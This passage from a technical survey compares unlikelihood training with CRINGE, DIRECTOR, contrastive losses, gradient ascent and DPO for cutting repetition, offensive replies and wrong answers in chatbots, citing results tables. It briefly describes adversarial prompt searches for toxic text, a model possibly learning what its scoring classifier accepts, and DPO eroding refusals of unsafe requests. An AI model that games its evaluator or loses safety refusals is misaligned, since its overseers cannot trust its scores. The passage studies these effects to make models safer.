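Facebook's researchers soon used unlikelihood training in a large chatbot, BlenderBot. *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (2020) describes using it to reduce phrases that the model produced more often than people do. To limit offensive language, the developers instead fine-tuned the model on conversations whose writers had been told to avoid it, and suggested adding a safety classifier, a separate model that labels messages as safe or offensive.

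Later that year, *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2020) compared many ways of making BlenderBot safer but did not test unlikelihood training, even though four of its six authors had worked on the first unlikelihood paper, its extension to dialogue, or both. It cites the first paper only on models' tendency to copy their input and on the limits of perplexity as a measure.

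Xu, Ju and colleagues had data suitable for unlikelihood training, but used it to train a safety classifier instead. Crowdworkers held 5,784 conversations with chatbots while trying to provoke offensive replies, and labelled each message. About 40% of the 78,874 messages were offensive, and chatbots had written a third of those, which makes roughly 10,000 offensive replies with their contexts.

Their methods fall into two groups. One puts a classifier around the chatbot and changes the subject whenever it flags a message. The other changes the chatbot itself, for example by:

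- removing offensive examples from the training data
- adding a control token that marks each training reply as safe or unsafe, and always asking for "safe" in use
- replacing the reply in offensive training examples with a change of subject, which they call "baked-in" safety

People then judged replies to 180 conversations from the hostile collection. They rated 55.0% of the original BlenderBot's replies as acceptable, compared with 78.3% for the best baked-in model and 94.4% for BlenderBot with a classifier trained on the hostile conversations. Neither change made the chatbot significantly less engaging.

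Baked-in safety gives the model a specific reply to learn, which a penalty doesn't. Unlikelihood training shifts probability from the penalised text to other text the model already gives high probability, which after a hostile message may be another insult. Xu, Ju and colleagues saw a similar effect when they banned listed words during generation. The share of replies to Reddit conversations that a classifier flagged as offensive fell only from 10.0% to 9.1% or 7.9%, depending on the list, because the model could still produce offensive replies using permitted words.

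A reply can also be offensive because it agrees with an offensive comment. *Just Say No* (2021) found that people on Reddit agreed with 42% of offensive comments but only 13% of safe ones, and that chatbots trained on such data did the same. Its remedy was again controlled generation, which reduced offensive replies by 29%. Published work on offensive replies during these two years does not seem to have used unlikelihood training.

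### A direct test on offensive replies

In November 2022, Adolphs and colleagues directly compared unlikelihood training with their own method, CRINGE, and with DIRECTOR, which Arora and colleagues had also tested on repetition. They started from a 400-million-parameter version of BlenderBot, pre-trained on Reddit, and fine-tuned it on safe and offensive messages. They then gave it offensive comments from Wikipedia discussion pages and had a safety classifier judge its replies.

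DIRECTOR adds a second output layer to the language model. The usual layer gives each possible next token a probability, and the new layer estimates the chance that the token belongs to an acceptable reply. The model multiplies the two and rescales the results to sum to one:

p(token) ∝ p_language(token) · p_acceptable(token)^γ

where γ sets the classifier's influence. Suppose three tokens have language probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the second layer gives them 0.05, 0.9 and 0.9. With γ = 1, the final probabilities are about 0.08, 0.69 and 0.23. Arora and colleagues found that DIRECTOR was nearly as fast as the ordinary model, because both layers share the rest of the network, whereas an earlier method with a separate classifier took about nine times as long per reply.

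CRINGE leaves the network's design alone and changes the loss. For each token of an offensive reply, it draws an alternative from the model's five most probable other tokens, in proportion to their probabilities. The loss is

log(1 + exp(a(neg) − a(alt)))

where a(neg) is the logit of the unwanted token and a(alt) that of the alternative. The loss is small once the alternative ranks well above the unwanted token. Training lowers one logit and raises the other by the same amount, and leaves all other logits alone.

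The CRINGE penalty can be much stronger than the unlikelihood loss when the model spreads its probability over many tokens. If the unwanted token has probability 0.05 and the alternative 0.10, the unlikelihood loss pushes the unwanted token's logit down by 0.05, before any weighting. CRINGE pushes it down by 0.05/(0.05 + 0.10), or 0.33. The first word of an insult might well have a probability this low and still be among the model's most likely tokens. However, CRINGE assumes that the other most likely tokens are acceptable, as Adolphs and colleagues acknowledge, and after a hostile message they may not be.

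In the repeated version, the trained model writes new replies to the training prompts, a classifier labels them, and the model trains again on the enlarged data. The table gives the results for contradictory and offensive replies. The F1 scores come from ordinary conversations and are used to check that the model can still converse.

| Method | Safe replies | F1, safety models | Replies without contradiction | F1, contradiction models |
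|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 59.4% | 0.159 | 79.3% | 0.180 |
| Reranking by a classifier | 74.6% | 0.153 | 87.0% | 0.171 |
| Unlikelihood | 86.7% | 0.165 | 92.3% | 0.180 |
| DIRECTOR | 95.2% | 0.164 | 94.7% | 0.174 |
| CRINGE, one round | 94.5% | 0.165 | 95.3% | 0.184 |
| CRINGE, repeated | 99.9% | 0.166 | 96.5% | 0.184 |

Unlikelihood training removed about two thirds of the unsafe replies without lowering F1. It did better than reranking, in which the ordinary model writes several replies and a classifier picks the best, even though the reranker used the same classifier that scored the test. Reranking doesn't help when all the candidates are offensive. DIRECTOR and CRINGE both did better than unlikelihood training.

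The classifier that scored 99.9% of repeated CRINGE's replies as safe had also labelled its training replies, so the model may partly have learned what that classifier accepts. Adolphs and colleagues therefore repeated the check with the Perspective API, a Google service that rates the toxicity of text. It rated 77.2% of the ordinary model's replies as safe, 93.8% for unlikelihood, 97.5% for one round of CRINGE, 99.9% for repeated CRINGE and 100% for DIRECTOR. Repeated CRINGE still did better than unlikelihood on this check, but it no longer led DIRECTOR. By either measure, unlikelihood training left about two and a half times as many unsafe replies as one round of CRINGE. This comparison is the most informative because both methods learned from the same labelled messages and differ mainly in the penalty.

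The comparison with the ordinary model is harder to interpret because the unlikelihood model also had likelihood training on safe messages, which the ordinary model lacked. Adolphs and colleagues did not test that training without the penalty, so the two-thirds reduction can only be attributed to the whole procedure.

The classifier may also be too lenient. Arora and colleagues had people judge each model's replies to 150 of the offensive prompts, and they rated 107 of DIRECTOR's replies (71%) and 54 of the ordinary model's (36%) as safe. On the full test set, the classifier had rated at least 90% of DIRECTOR's replies and 61% of the ordinary model's as safe. The improvement was similar by either measure, but people judged a far larger share of the replies unsafe. People did not judge the replies produced after unlikelihood training, so its 86.7% is probably too high as well.

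A safe reply can still be a poor one. In Adolphs and colleagues' three printed examples, the model trained with CRINGE answers every hostile message with "I'm sorry", and in one it then asks about pets. The F1 scores don't measure how well the model handles hostile messages, because they come from friendly conversations.

Adolphs and colleagues also tried the methods on about 22,000 conversations in which people had marked each chatbot reply as good or bad for any reason. Unlikelihood training was nearly as good as the alternatives. It raised the F1 of a 2.7-billion-parameter BlenderBot from 0.149 to 0.175, compared with 0.175 for the best version of DIRECTOR and 0.178 for CRINGE. Some of this gain must also come from likelihood training on the good replies.

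Later researchers looked for more precise ways to use offensive examples. In *Learn What NOT to Learn*, Khalatbari, Bang and colleagues (2023) first train one model on safe conversations and another on toxic ones. They then train the chatbot to move its next-token probabilities towards the safe model's and away from the toxic model's. In principle, this avoids the problem He and Glass had with "you", because training should barely change the probability of a word that is equally likely under both models. *Refining Positive and Toxic Samples for Dual Safety Self-Alignment of LLMs* (2025) still uses unlikelihood training. It combines likelihood training on safe replies with a token-level unlikelihood loss on toxic ones, much as Li, Roller and colleagues had done for contradictions.

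## Side effects of the penalty and its place in later training

### Where the removed probability goes

The penalty shifts probability from unwanted tokens mostly to tokens that were already probable, so a good replacement gains much only if it was already one of them.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration*, object that the loss raises "irrelevant" tokens, those that are neither the true next token nor a negative candidate. The penalty by itself does this, but in token-level training the likelihood term outweighs the effect unless the candidates are probable enough. The objection is stronger when the model trains on its own loops or on a bad reply, where no likelihood term applies. With a single candidate, the penalty then raises the logit of every other token, however improbable the candidate is.

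Jiang and colleagues also saw text break down in practice. They fine-tuned the small GPT-2 on Wikitext-103 with the token-level penalty and then the sequence-level one. At their usual learning rate, the model often wrote strings of unrelated words, or repeated one word such as "blind" or "chin" many times in a row, so they had to cut the rate to a tenth. Even then, late in a continuation, the word the model chose was almost always only slightly more probable than the alternatives. One would expect this if the penalty takes probability from repeats and spreads it over everything else.

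Their remedy is to compare the negative candidates with the true token directly:

log(1 + Σ exp(a(c) − a(true)))

Here a is a logit, and the sum runs over candidates c from only the previous 60 tokens. The loss lowers the candidates' logits, raises the true token's, and leaves all other logits unchanged. Jiang and colleagues add it to ordinary likelihood training. Under greedy search, repetition was 50.9% for the ordinary model, 14.4% with both unlikelihood penalties and 0.8% with the contrastive loss, compared with 1.1% in human text.

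The contrastive loss prevented more loops than unlikelihood training, but its perplexity on 50-token passages was 64.0, compared with 27.4 for unlikelihood. On 512-token passages, the two methods had similar perplexity (18.7 and 18.9). Crowdworkers who compared continuations with little repetition preferred the contrastive model by 48% to 43%, which is not a significant difference. There is therefore no clear evidence that the contrastive loss improved the text in other ways.

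This remedy needs a true token, which a reply labelled offensive doesn't supply. Adolphs and colleagues designed CRINGE for such cases, and it draws the alternative from the model's own top predictions. For example, if the unwanted token has a probability of 60% and two others have 30% and 10%, one gradient step of size 0.1 on the logits with the unlikelihood penalty alone raises the third token from 10% to 10.35%. The same step with CRINGE, using the second token as the alternative, raises the third to 10.18%, about half the gain. CRINGE also raises the second token further, to 32.7% instead of 32.0%, which is a disadvantage if that token begins another insult.

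### Unlikelihood and gradient ascent compared

Gradient ascent on unwanted text, the method He and Glass used against malicious replies, minimises log p, where p is the probability of the unwanted token. Unlikelihood training minimises −log(1 − p). The derivative with respect to the token's logit is 1 − p for log p and p for the unlikelihood loss. When the token is rare, gradient ascent therefore still pushes its logit down by almost 1, while the unlikelihood loss pushes it down by almost 0.

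| Probability of the unwanted token | Unlikelihood loss | Unlikelihood push | Gradient ascent loss | Gradient ascent push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.92 | −0.6 | −0.51 | −0.4 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.01 | −4.6 | −0.99 |

When a token's probability is 0.6, unlikelihood training pushes it down somewhat harder than gradient ascent does. At 0.01, gradient ascent pushes 99 times as hard. The unlikelihood loss can't fall below zero, so making an already rare token rarer reduces it by almost nothing. The gradient ascent loss is −13.8 at a probability of one in a million, and training can always lower it further.

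The gap between the unlikelihood loss and gradient ascent widens over many steps. In a vocabulary of only two tokens, 100 steps, each applying a tenth of the push, lower an unwanted token's probability from 1% to about 0.8% under the unlikelihood loss, and to about two in a hundred billion under gradient ascent. The unlikelihood loss may therefore be too weak if the token begins a threat. Gradient ascent lowers the probability far more than anyone needs, and in a real network each further step can disturb other predictions because all tokens share the same weights.

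At any one position, the unlikelihood gradient equals the gradient ascent gradient multiplied by the odds, p/(1 − p). Both methods therefore shift the removed probability to the same tokens and differ only in the size of the shift. The difference matters most for low-probability tokens. Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 70%, 20%, 9% and 1%, and the last is penalised. One step of gradient ascent changes them to 71.2%, 19.3%, 8.6% and 0.9%. The two middle tokens, which were not targets, together lose about seven times as much probability as the penalised one, and all the lost probability goes to the top token. With the unlikelihood loss, the changes are about a hundredth as large.

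*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this the squeezing effect, a name from Ren and Sutherland's *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, and points out that negative gradients are common in current training, including methods that make models forget data and several kinds of preference training. The effect is a reason to prefer the unlikelihood loss when the unwanted text is already improbable.

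### Harmless tokens in bad replies

When the label covers a whole reply, this advantage can become a weakness. Suppose an offensive reply contains "I want to hurt you", and the model gives "to" a probability of 0.95 after "want" and "hurt" a probability of 0.02 after "to". The unlikelihood loss pushes "to" down by 0.95 and "hurt" by 0.02, so almost all of the penalty falls on a harmless word. Gradient ascent pushes them down by 0.05 and 0.98, so it mostly lowers "hurt".

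The unlikelihood loss suits repetition because the most probable tokens inside a loop are the unwanted ones. When the loss is applied to an offensive reply, it often penalizes grammatical words that acceptable text also uses, because those are often the most probable tokens. Likelihood training on acceptable text then has to raise their probability again, unless someone exempts common words from the penalty, as He and Glass did.

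In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) show how much the problem can matter when the penalty covers a lot of text. They trained 124-million-parameter language models from scratch on 3.3 billion tokens and compared several ways of using a classifier's scores for each sentence. Their unlikelihood method used likelihood training on sentences with good scores and applied the loss −log(1 − p) to every token in the others. Filtering dropped documents with bad average scores. Conditional training marked each sentence as good or bad with a control token, much as Xu, Ju and colleagues had done for whole replies.

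Korbak and colleagues then had another language model search for prompts that would provoke toxic text. The table shows the average toxicity, from 0 to 1, of each model's replies to the worst prompt found for it. It also shows scores on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, after further training on each test. The last column is for separate models that they trained to avoid personal information, such as names and phone numbers.

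| Training | Toxicity, worst prompt | GLUE, toxicity models | GLUE, personal-information models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 0.96 | 72.1 | 72.1 |
| Conditional | 0.16 | 71.4 | 72.5 |
| Filtering | – | 71.0 | 71.4 |
| Unlikelihood | 0.008 | 68.8 | 72.9 |

Unlikelihood training gave by far the best protection against hostile prompts meant to elicit toxic text, and it also worked well on a fixed set of difficult prompts. But it lowered the model's GLUE score by over three points, and the model did very badly at predicting the last word of a passage. Conditional training gave less protection but preserved nearly all of the model's ability. It cut average toxicity from 0.0141 to 0.0011 when the model generated text without a prompt. Korbak and colleagues recommend conditional training as the best overall compromise.

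The side effects were probably large because they penalised so much text. Their settings appear to count a sentence as toxic if the classifier gave it more than a 0.078% chance of being so, which must include many harmless sentences. A higher threshold might have reduced the side effects.

For personal information, the pattern was reversed. GLUE scores didn't fall, but unlikelihood training reduced such information only slightly and was the least robust method against hostile prompts. This may be because the digits of a phone number are hard to predict. Each has a low probability, so the penalty's gradient is small for the digits and large for the predictable words around them. Korbak and colleagues did not test this explanation.

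### Preference-based training

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of replies, and developers train a separate reward model to predict which reply people will prefer. They then train the language model to write replies that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to train on the comparisons without a separate reward model. For each reply, let s be the log of its probability under the model being trained minus the log of its probability under the original model. The loss of their method, DPO, is

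−log σ(β · (s(preferred) − s(rejected)))

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)) and β is a constant, often 0.1. The gradient raises the log probability of the preferred reply and lowers that of the rejected one, so it contains gradient ascent on unwanted text. However, DPO multiplies both by a weight that shrinks as the model learns to separate the pair. With β = 0.1, the weight starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.05 once the difference in s reaches 30.

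Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO with a baseline they call "unlikelihood", citing Welleck and colleagues. The baseline maximises log p of the preferred reply and minimises log p of the rejected one, which is likelihood training plus gradient ascent, not the unlikelihood loss. They used it in an experiment on writing positive film reviews, but left it out of the summarisation and dialogue experiments because its output was mostly meaningless. One of their two sample summaries, of a post about a girl who hadn't answered her texts, consists almost entirely of the word "when". The other begins with a few words about an old woman tripping, then also repeats "when".

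They blame unconstrained minimisation of likelihood, and the arithmetic is consistent with that explanation. If training makes the preferred reply e⁵ times less probable and the rejected one e¹⁰ times less probable, the baseline's loss falls by 5 (with equal weights), although both replies have become less likely. The loss can keep falling in this way without limit. The unlikelihood loss would stop improving from such changes once the rejected tokens were rare, so the experiment is evidence against gradient ascent, not against Welleck and colleagues' method.

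Readers may also wrongly infer from the shared name that one method descends from another. Rafailov and colleagues derive DPO from the RLHF objective and use unlikelihood only as a comparison. The idea of lowering the scores of bad outputs is also older than unlikelihood training, and Welleck and colleagues trace it to methods such as the structured perceptron of 2002. CRINGE does have a documented line of descent, since Adolphs and colleagues describe it as a generalisation of Jiang and colleagues' loss, which was developed in response to unlikelihood training.

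DPO's loss depends only on the difference between the two replies' log-probabilities, so it too can make both replies less probable. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the preferred reply's probability. They trained models with DPO on a single prompt with one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, while the probability of "Yes" rose.

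The calculations above can't predict this because they assume that training can move each logit freely. A real model computes each logit by multiplying its internal state by a vector for that token, and words with similar meanings tend to have similar vectors. Suppose, for simplicity, that each vector is a single number, with 1.5 for "Never", 1 for "No" and −1 for "Yes". To favour "No" over "Never", training moves the state in the direction 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. This changes the logits in proportion to −0.75 for "Never", −0.5 for "No" and +0.5 for "Yes". "No" gains on "Never", as intended, but "Yes" gains on both.

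The same thing happened with whole replies. Razin and colleagues used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of replies the model had written itself. For over 70% of the prompts, both replies were refusals, so the training lowered the probability of one refusal to favour another. The model's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%.

Adding a likelihood term for the preferred reply prevented the fall. Training on only the 5% of pairs whose replies differed most, by a measure based on the model's internal states, worked better. Unlikelihood training already includes a likelihood term, which should give it some protection. But its penalty also acts through shared vectors, so penalising one word can lower the probability of similar words, which is useful for other insults but harmful for polite refusals.

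DPO's shrinking weight doesn't fully solve the problem of rare text either. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of models that handle images and text, traces the squeezing effect to "easy negatives", rejected answers that the model can already tell apart from the preferred ones. It finds that DPO's weight often doesn't reduce the push on them enough. The unlikelihood loss reduces the push on each token according to that token's probability.

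### Learning from wrong answers

Removed probability goes to whatever the model already favours, which can also be an advantage. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) had models write eight answers to each of 7,500 mathematics problems, checked the answers, and trained the models on the results. One version of the training ignored the correct answers and only lowered the probability of the wrong ones.

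After training that penalized only wrong answers, Qwen3-4B, an open model, solved 94.0% of the test problems at the first attempt. It solved 93.9% after GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that uses both right and wrong answers, and training only on correct answers did not improve it. The model could already reach 94.5% in its "thinking" mode, which Zhu and colleagues had switched off. The training therefore probably brought out an ability the model had rather than teaching it new mathematics. Zhu and colleagues similarly argue that lowering the probability of a wrong step moves probability to other steps that were already fairly likely, and in a capable model some of those are right.

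Their method gives every token in a wrong answer the same negative reward, including the correct steps before the mistake. Yet it didn't produce the nonsense that Rafailov and colleagues saw. One likely reason is that the model wrote the answers itself. In Zhu and colleagues' analysis, the push on a token's logit is proportional to p(1 − p), which is gradient ascent's push of 1 − p multiplied by p, the chance that the model writes the token. This product is 0.24 when p is 0.6 and 0.0099 when p is 0.01. It nearly matches the unlikelihood push for rare tokens, and fades in the same way as they become rarer, but it is much weaker for nearly certain ones. The word "to" in the earlier example would get a push of 0.05 instead of unlikelihood's 0.95, so correct and predictable steps in a wrong answer mostly survive.

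The similarity is mathematical, since Zhu and colleagues start from reinforcement learning, but it suggests that a penalty works best on mistakes the model is likely to make. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) takes this further by training a separate model to write wrong solutions with plausible reasoning for use as negative examples. It cites a 2025 finding by Hamdan and Yuret that a model learns much more from near misses than from random wrong answers. This need not conflict with Razin and colleagues' advice to use pairs that differ clearly, because a near miss in mathematics contains a real error, while many of the rejected replies Razin and colleagues studied were refusals, just like the preferred ones.
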